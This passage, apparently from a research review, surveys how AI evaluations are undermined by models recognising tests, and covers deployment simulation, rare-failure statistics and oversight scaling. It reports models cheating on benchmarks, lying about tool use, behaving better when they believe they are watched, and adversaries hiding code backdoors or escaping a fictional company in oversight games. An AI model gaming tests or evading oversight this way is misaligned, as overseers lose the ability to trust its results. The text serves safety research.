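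The effect on Claude Opus 4.6 was smaller. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding of "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic accepted that the model might therefore help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. But it also offered a more benign explanation, that the model recognises misuse partly by suspecting a test. If so, it would be just as suspicious of real attempts at misuse.

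Steering a model to change whether it recognises a test can also change how it behaves in other ways. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four of the methods from Anthropic's system cards on Kimi-K2.5, an open model. Only one transferred, and it changed the model's harmfulness as well as its awareness of being tested. An increase in misbehaviour after steering may therefore come partly from steering's direct effect on harmfulness, not only from the change in awareness.

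In work for the 2026 ICLR conference, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, so they knew in advance how it would react. It added type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it recognised a test and left them out otherwise. It treated any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), steering then made the model behave during a test as it did with real users. This is good evidence that steering can work, but the habit was harmless and the researchers had chosen it. Steering might be less effective on a model that had come to hide its conduct without researchers intending it.

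A cruder way to change whether a model recognizes a test is to describe the situation in the prompt. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 35 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. That fell to 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said the situation was real.

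Both statements made the models more cautious, so the drop under grading does not by itself mean they behave better for graders than for users. Calling the situation hypothetical produced the largest increase, 30 points of compliance in one mid-sized model, but no framing raised the average across all models by more than 0.1 points.

### Awareness that the model does not state

To check whether a probe detects unstated awareness, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign appeared in over 99% of answers on two standard question sets and in about 15% of answers to real users' messages. When they told the model in the prompt that it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on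 every set they tried.

They then tested whether three kinds of internal reading could predict the sign. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72, and all three were close to chance on at least one set of prompts. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case because their model relied on conspicuous cues. Failing to detect awareness in a leading model with such tools is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none.

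Their model is less informative about the suspicion that matters most in safety tests. It responded to the format of exam-like questions but rarely to the intent behind a request, and it produced the sign in only 5% of answers to one set of harmful requests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that steering could make a specially trained model behave more as it did under test without a matching increase in how often it mentioned tests. A model's awareness of being tested can therefore affect its behaviour without appearing in the text that monitors read.

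### What developers and outside evaluators report

Anthropic found significantly more stated awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. It also found significant awareness in Claude Mythos 5, and this awareness was "not always verbalized".

Anthropic used a stricter measure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested contributed to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

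The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much better or worse these choices were than the ones the model would otherwise have made. The criticism is fair, because without that estimate nobody can correct the audit results for the model's awareness of being tested.

The size of the correction can depend heavily on how many tests a model recognises. In the worst case, it misbehaves only when it does not recognise the test, and then

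rate when unaware = observed rate ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, and only when it does not recognise that it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of tests, it misbehaves in 10% of the runs it does not recognise. If it recognises 95%, that rate is 40%. A model that recognised every test could show no misbehaviour in testing, however often it misbehaved in use.

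At least one outside evaluator has declined to draw a conclusion for this reason. Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to assess its alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that Apollo considered its own results unreliable, according to Heidari and colleagues. The refusal was useful because many readers would have taken a low published rate of misbehaviour as assurance.

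In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe how the UK's AI Security Institute gave four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, opportunities to sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage. When the models reasoned in writing, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it was slightly better at identifying tests when asked. Souly and colleagues called the result initial evidence and warned that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

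Redwood Research argues that even many different tests together add little assurance, because similar problems affect many of them, including models' awareness of being tested and undetected sandbagging.

### When models behave worse in tests

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI relied on in a post about how it measures alignment. They tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

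The models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Their success depended most on what they guessed the test was measuring. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, so a model that makes this guess has a reason to ignore the warning.

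Hsu and Arnesen say they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, but their result still qualifies the earlier conclusion that a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. A failure shows that the model can behave badly, but it may be a poor guide to how often the model does so with real users. The study is not reassuring about passed tests either, because the models' success depended on correctly guessing what the evaluator wanted.

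Other work suggests different reasons why models behave badly in tests. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if doing so seems to have no real consequences. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes some misaligned behaviour to models trying to please the people studying them.

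Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about testing into the reasoning of open models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. Apollo and OpenAI did a similar experiment with a different outcome, but they used different models and tasks, so both results can be right. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect of awareness of testing for each model and each kind of behaviour, because they can't predict its size or direction.

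### Whether the problem grows with capability

If models' awareness of being tested comes mainly from their size, larger models will have more of it, but if it comes mainly from particular kinds of training, developers might be able to avoid it.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* supports the first view. It used probes on 15 models, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found that evaluation awareness increased with model size following a power law.

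Nayan and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they asked 37 open models to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. A tenfold increase in model size raised AUROC by only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised it by between 0.05 and 0.17, while letting models reason at length made no reliable difference.

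Much of the models' ability to recognize tests was sensitivity to format. When the researchers used prompts that separated a benchmark's appearance from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and one model that had done well dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, almost exactly chance. The models' internal activity also predicted their answers poorly. Only one of fifteen pairs of awareness measures was significantly correlated, so awareness could increase with model size on one measure and depend mostly on training on another.

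Evidence from larger systems also suggests that training increases models' awareness of being tested. Hobbhahn reports that stated awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one OpenAI model, during reinforcement learning that rewarded capability. In the study on scheming, the researchers removed examples that mentioned tests from part of the training data, but awareness still rose. Heidari and colleagues found that in Olmo3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the share of answers with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% before instruction tuning to 6.1% in the final reasoning version.

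The training that seems to increase models' awareness of being tested also makes them useful, so developers are unlikely to give it up. OpenAI says that each new generation is better at detecting tests.

How a model responds to recognising a test may change independently of how well it recognises tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice describes the work as very tentative. If the result holds up, evidence about how Fable 5.1 responded to tests would have been misleading about how Fable 5.2 does.

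A model's size does not seem to determine how much its behavior changes when it may be watched. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models chose whether to follow a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when the prompt suggested that someone might monitor their answers, with average increases of about 5 to 50 percentage points. The model with the largest increase had 70 billion parameters, and its increase was more than twice that of a much larger model.

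### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues built a test environment that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, by studying its tools and how it sends requests. When they used this environment for ordinary coding tasks, no model could reliably distinguish the results from real work. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models could still recognise tests for sabotage, because the tasks were unusual.

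More realistic surroundings may not stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues point out that this suspicion need not invalidate a test if the same task would also arouse it in real use. But it would be a serious problem if the model waited to misbehave until it was certain that nobody was testing it.

Models' mistaken beliefs also make it harder to build realistic tests. Hobbhahn recalls that one OpenAI model would not believe that a successor called o4 or o5 existed, so the testers had to rewrite the scenario to fit its beliefs. OpenAI has found that inconsistent responses from tools can show a model that it is in a simulation, even one based on real conversations, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Relying on realistic tests therefore assumes that testers will get better at imitating real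 use as fast as models get better at detecting tests. Models can also be dangerous when they mistake real situations for tests, as in incidents in 2026 when they took real targets for simulated ones.

Steering doesn't require a test that perfectly imitates real use, but it does require access to the model's internals and a way to completely suppress its recognition of the test. In Donnelly and colleagues' model, the best steering method reduced how often the section sign appeared on one question set only from 99.7% to 90.6%. Anthropic found that steering Claude Opus 4.6 reduced stated awareness but had much less effect on unstated awareness. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy might only make awareness less visible. A more capable model might also notice that someone had altered its internal activity.

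Evidence from real use does not require a model to mistake a test for real use. OpenAI now combines fixed tests, monitoring of training and use, and AI auditors that search for failures. The auditors can find faults that fixed tests miss, but РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that their findings do not show how often those faults occur in practice. Developers can also replay past users' conversations using a new model before its release.

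Real traffic is most useful for detecting common, moderate harms. It can reveal a dangerous tendency only if the model gets a chance to act on it, monitors notice, and people can still recover afterwards. Years of ordinary coding requests might never give a model a realistic chance to escape its developer's control. If one arose, waiting to see what the model did would be the kind of uncontrolled test that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about.

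Developers could instead try to train models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. Anthropic includes this goal in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. If the training succeeded completely, evaluators would no longer need to hide their tests. But to confirm that it had, they would have to observe the model when it was convinced that the situation was real.

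## Whether results from one model predict the next

The simplest forecast about a new model is that it will misbehave as often as the last one did. OpenAI has compared this forecast with deployment simulation, which runs users' past conversations through the new model before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports how well both forecasts did when the company released GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

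### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. Another model grades the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers record the resulting rates as their forecast.
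5. After release, the same graders go through real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 kinds.

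| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Because the replayed conversations are taken from real ones, they contain few signs that the new model is being tested. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test.

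A developer deciding whether to release a model first needs to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the standard tests did so in 7 (54%).

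Thirteen cases is a small sample, and nine of them come from earlier releases that the researchers analysed in retrospect. Three of the standard tests' six errors were ties, because the tests elicited no extremist content from either the old model or the new one. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the standard tests 16 times. This is the fairer comparison for a developer, because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot.

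The forecast and real rates also correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs from three releases. But every version of the model fabricates facts far more often than it praises extremists, so any forecast that gets this order right will correlate well with the outcome. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the forecast that nothing changes. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both.

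Williams and colleagues had also committed in advance to a formal comparison of the two forecasts. It scores each one by how improbable it made the real count:

score = −[K log r + (N − K) log(1 − r)] ÷ N

Here r is the forecast rate and K is the number of bad replies among N real ones. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours but slightly worse on average. If the two forecasts were equally good, the simulation would compare at least this well by chance about two-thirds of the time (p = 0.66).

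Three misbehaviours largely determined the average scores. The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they became more common. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation's forecast was 21 times too low, while the no-change forecast was only about three times too low. Without calculator hacking, the two average scores would have been nearly equal.

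The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. On 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results, they replaced them with forecasts from an improved simulation. They later corrected two errors, one of which had made the forecast of no change look worse than it was. The simulation did not clearly beat the forecast of no change at any of these three stages.

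*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) looked for the source of its largest forecasting errors by having GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations it had already had with users. The misbehaviour rates in these replies still differed from the real ones, so the replay must have differed from the real product in some way. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The paper calls this good news, because a faulty copy is easier to fix than a change in what users ask for. But the researchers could make this diagnosis only after the release, when they had GPT-5.4's real conversations to compare, so a developer can't tell before a release which of its forecasts is 21 times too low.

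The simulation was most useful where behaviour changed. For GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted 8 of those more accurately than the forecast of no change did. Its audit would also have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, though this is only one misbehaviour and a fairly common one. Developers have good reason to investigate a forecast rise before release, even if its size is wrong, but much less reason to be reassured by a forecast fall, as calculator hacking showed.

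### From one release to a larger step

The study covers only some uses of OpenAI's models. It excludes business customers, programmers using the company's programming interface or its coding tool, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who have not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The simulation produces one reply at a time, so it could miss harms that develop over a long exchange, although early experiments with several turns did not improve the forecasts much. Grading also depends on the model's written reasoning to reveal its intentions, particularly to detect deception.

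Agents are harder to replay because their actions change the systems they work on. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the researchers want to forecast, so they have another model simulate its tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only connections to other services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% that a perfect imitation would achieve. Realistic simulation removes one source of error, but it doesn't show that forecasts for a new agent will be accurate.

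Outside evaluators have no private conversations to replay. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. It gave useful estimates for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six misbehaviours most closely connected with agents' work than for the others. People gave models little of that work in those years, so WildChat contains few of the situations in which these misbehaviours occur.

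Replaying recent conversations would have the same problem with a much more capable model. If nobody has let a model run a company's network, there is no record of that work to replay. Williams and colleagues accept this limit and warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning abrupt changes in what a model can do or has access to.

Deployment simulation also requires the new model to exist, because it runs that model on old conversations to predict how it will behave in new ones. Only the forecast that misbehaviour rates will stay the same infers a new model's behaviour from its predecessor's. Over a single release, that forecast was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of 20 misbehaviours. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, although a few cases make a large difference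 at such low rates.

On the step-by-step view, developers do not need to forecast distant models this way, because they can run a new simulation before every release and correct the method whenever a forecast fails. This is a good answer for familiar misbehaviour in chat, and OpenAI's published errors are an example of the approach working. However, it does not cover a first failure that nobody could correct.

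The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI altered the models' standing instructions while they were in use, which may explain some of the weekly variation.

### Failures too rare to observe

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Any method that counts failures has a limit of this kind. If each of n independent trials has the same chance p of failing, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p, at 95% confidence, is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

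(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 100,000 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a model answering a billion messages a day would fail on 30,000 of them. To show that failures occur less than once in ten million messages, evaluators would need about 30 million clean trials.

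The trials also have to be independent and resemble the situations of interest. Evaluators who ask 1,000 questions 100 times each get 100,000 answers but test only 1,000 questions. If one possible question in 500 always drew out a harmful answer, there would be a 13.5% chance that the evaluators had picked none of those questions, and repeating the ones they had picked would not reduce that chance. A bound from ordinary chats also does not apply to situations that never arise in them.

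Engineers had faced this problem long before with aircraft, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is not as extravagant as it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing could justify that level of confidence in software. They assumed a constant failure rate and no prior knowledge of what it was. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running for another t hours without one is then

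t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Someone who already has good reason to trust a system can start from a higher level of confidence, and a developer's record with earlier products might provide that reason. Littlewood and Strigini therefore worked out what such a record is worth. If all n earlier products met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet it is

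(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Five successes give 86%, and twenty give 95%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes the new product is of the same kind as the earlier ones. They pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software were, so nobody could say how much an old product's record should count for a new one. A developer that has released five models without a disaster has a similar record, which is least informative about a model that can do something the first five could not.

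Engineers outside software often build trust in a design by changing it a little at a time and using each version long enough to collect a convincing record. Littlewood and Strigini thought this approach was desirable for software too, but convincing only if the parts of the system interact in simple, well-understood ways. In some large programs, fixes had eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. AI developers would struggle to meet these conditions because further training can change a model's behaviour in ways they did not intend, and a successor often arrives within months.

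In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier work and found its basic message still valid, although they denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could show. Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, but once a test is long enough, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and whatever judges the results can be trusted. Deployment simulation has the same weakness, because a million clean replies provide no assurance about a kind of deception that the grader cannot recognise.

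Evaluators can learn more from each question if they measure how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each question draws out a harmful answer. They do this from repeated answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to words. A question that has produced only refusals so far may still have a small chance of success. They found that the probability for the riskiest questions grows predictably as the number of questions increases:

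−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

Q(n) is the probability that the riskiest of about n questions succeeds, and C and k are constants estimated from the ten riskiest questions in a small sample.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions makes a hypothetical model fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 makes it fail once in 100. The number of zeros has halved, from four to two. If it halves again each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 questions would make the model fail once in 10 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in three. An evaluator who asked each of the first 100 questions once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

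Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using questions about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, they were that close 72% of the time. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of a useful answer. A possible tenfold error is large when the harm is catastrophic, but the forecast still gives much more warning than a report that no test failed.

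The method extrapolates from a few questions to many, with the model and the kind of question unchanged. But attackers adapt their questions to the model, and people find new uses for new abilities. The largest simulated deployment was at most a thousand times the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of questions, but they lacked the resources to check.

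Two newer methods find rare failures with less computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect harmful answers from it, and correct for how much the alteration changed each answer's probability. If the unsafe version gives a certain answer once in ten attempts and the real model is 10,000 times less likely to give it, the real model's estimated rate is one in 100,000.

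In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. They find prompts that lead to moderately bad answers, search near them for prompts that lead to worse ones, and multiply the probabilities of the stages. Three stages with a probability of one in ten each, for example, give a probability of one in a thousand. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The prompts are artificial, and the researchers caution that the results do not estimate how often these failures occur in real use.

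All of these methods need an existing model and a definition of failure. They work by finding faint signs of that failure in a sample, so they can reduce the number of trials evaluators need. But they do not answer Yudkowsky and Soares's objection, because a model that would misbehave only in a situation missing from the sample may show no sign of it.

### Forecasts of what later models will be able to do

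Unlike deployment simulation, capability forecasts have to predict models that nobody has trained yet. Forecasters usually extend a trend in test scores. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), for example, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, as METR does for its time horizon. The institute has published successive estimates, and later models exceeded the trends.

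The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is also substantially underestimating progress.

An error in an estimated doubling time compounds. If a developer expects the length of tasks that models can complete to double every eight months, but it doubles every four, then after one year models will manage tasks 8 times as long as before, rather than the expected 2.8 times. After two years, the factor will be 64 rather than 8. A safety buffer of three doublings will last one year instead of the two the developer planned for.

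The obvious response is to plan for faster progress than the trend suggests. Two records from a period of rapid progress don't prove that the next forecast will also be too low. But a developer that expects too much progress prepares protections before it needs them, while one that expects too little may not have them ready in time.

An accurate forecast of an overall score can still miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and models go abruptly from failing each task to solving it, but at different times for different tasks. The average score then rises smoothly. Its trend may predict how many more tasks the next model will solve, but not which ones. Similarly, deployment simulation's forecasts correlated strongly with the real rates, but one forecast was 21 times too low.

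An ability that requires many steps can also appear faster than the steps improve. If an attack has 20 independent steps and all of them must succeed, its chance of success is the chance for one step raised to the power of 20:

| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Tests of single steps show a modest improvement, from 80% to 95%, while the attack goes from almost never working to working more than a third of the time. The change is less abrupt if the model can notice a failed step and try again. In either case, a forecaster who knows the steps can calculate roughly when the attack will become practical, so the precursor tests in safety frameworks can give real warning of it. This calculation isn't possible for an attack whose steps haven't been worked out.

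Developers could test forecasts of specific abilities the way OpenAI tested its forecasts of behaviour. Before training a model, they would record which dangerous tasks they expect it to manage and which they expect it to fail, and afterwards they would publish their errors. Good evidence would take a long time to accumulate. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if ten forecasts that an ability would not appear had all come true, there would still be a one-in-twelve chance that the ability appears despite an eleventh such forecast. That assumes the eleventh model resembles the first ten.

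## Whether safety measures keep working on stronger models

Deployment simulation forecasts how a new model will behave with whatever safeguards its developer has given it. Whether a particular safety measure will still work, unchanged, on a stronger model is a separate question. A developer could forecast ordinary behaviour well and still misjudge the safety measure, because a monitor may fail only once a model is capable enough to evade it.

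An informative experiment on whether a safety measure keeps working on stronger models must meet three conditions. Researchers must finalize the measure before the test, because repairing it after it fails shows only that they could repair it. The stronger model must have played no part in developing the measure. Researchers must also state in advance how well they expect the measure to work, because otherwise they can describe almost any partial success as a success. Few published experiments meet all three conditions.

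### Training methods tried on larger models

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained stronger models on answers supplied by weaker ones, and the stronger models generally outperformed the weaker ones. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, treat this "weak-to-strong generalization" as one of three routes to supervising systems beyond human ability. The second is for people and AI models to work together on problems that neither could solve alone, and the third is for models to refine their answers without human supervision. The 2023 experiments showed that a strong model can learn from a weaker model's flawed answers, but they did not test a safety measure against a strong model that had a reason to resist it.

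A study from August 2026 comes closer to the experiment described above. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on a single processor, saw how the trained model scored on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. The score for each benchmark was

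share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

For example, raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap. The best methods' results ranged from closing 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored.

The researchers then applied a leading method for each problem to a larger model, with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters, that the agents had not used to develop it. The improvement carried over in all ten cases on a benchmark the agents had never seen. However, the researchers had used that benchmark on the smaller models to choose among the leading methods. A separate audit, in which another AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation, provides cleaner evidence because the researchers had not used it to make that choice. The methods helped on almost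 every problem in the audit too.

This success covers only small increases in model size. The researchers trained each larger model afresh, which showed that the training recipe carries over but did not test whether it can restrain a model that is working against it. In six of the ten pairs, the larger model was at most twice the size of the smaller one. Four pairs, including the 4.7-fold one, came from different model families, so the difference in capability may not match the difference in size. No model had more than about 14 billion parameters. Within that range, a model 4.7 times larger is not different in kind, because it is still nowhere near able to defeat its overseers.

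Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable. They also point out that some failures may be too minor in weak models for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, yet become dangerous in a successor. The agents would then have no benchmark to work on.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways of training a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of it in the released version. This gives some support to the inductive step in Garriga-Alonso's argument, in which model N helps to align model N+1. But the two models had similar scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, 156 and 158. Sonnet 5 also developed its method by testing it on the model it was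 meant to fix, so the result does not show that a safety measure chosen in advance would have worked.

### Oversight as the gap widens

Another way to hold a measure fixed is to keep the overseer the same and replace only the model it oversees. Kim and colleagues did this with debate, in which one model defends the right answer, another defends a wrong one, and a judge decides between them. With GPT-4 Turbo in all three roles, the judge was right 62.2% of the time. When the stronger GPT-4o took over defending the wrong answer, the judge's accuracy fell to 60.3%.

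The drop is small enough that chance might explain it, and the two models were close in ability. Accuracy rose to 67.5% when GPT-4o defended the right answer, and to 69.1% when it filled all three roles. So oversight can improve as models do, if the overseers and their helpers improve too.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens over larger gaps. They had many models play four games, each model taking the part of the overseer in some rounds and of its adversary in others. From the results they gave every model two ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, on which

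chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((A − O) ÷ 400))

Here A is the adversary's rating and O is the overseer's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time, and if the adversary is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins 9% of the time. The researchers then fitted lines showing how skill in each game rises with general ability, which they measured by Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) ratings. A 400-point gap in those ratings means that users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

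| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is barely better than the 50% expected if the judge guessed. All four estimates already assume the best possible number of intermediate steps, with each model that passes oversight becoming the overseer of the next. Success generally falls further as the gap grows.

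Whether intermediate steps help depends on whom the oversight task favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final model is 400 points more able than the first overseer, and that skill at the task rises point for point with general ability. If the task favours neither side at equal ability, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 points both succeed only 6% of the time. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and four steps 52%. Intermediate steps therefore help only if the task is easier for the overseer than for the model being overseen, and even then, adding more steps can eventually lower the chance of success.

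Engels and colleagues found that extra ability helped overseers more than adversaries in three of the games. Backdoor Code was the exception, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a hidden fault that worked. They were no better at getting a working fault past the overseer.

The numbers in the table are extrapolated from the fitted lines on the assumption that the steps are independent. The researchers told the models to play an adversary instead of training them to be one, and describing an escape in a game is much easier than carrying one out. The hidden faults were often obvious to people. The estimates are too rough to use as probabilities that oversight of a real system will fail, but they give reason to doubt that a method that works between models of similar capability will work across a large capability gap.

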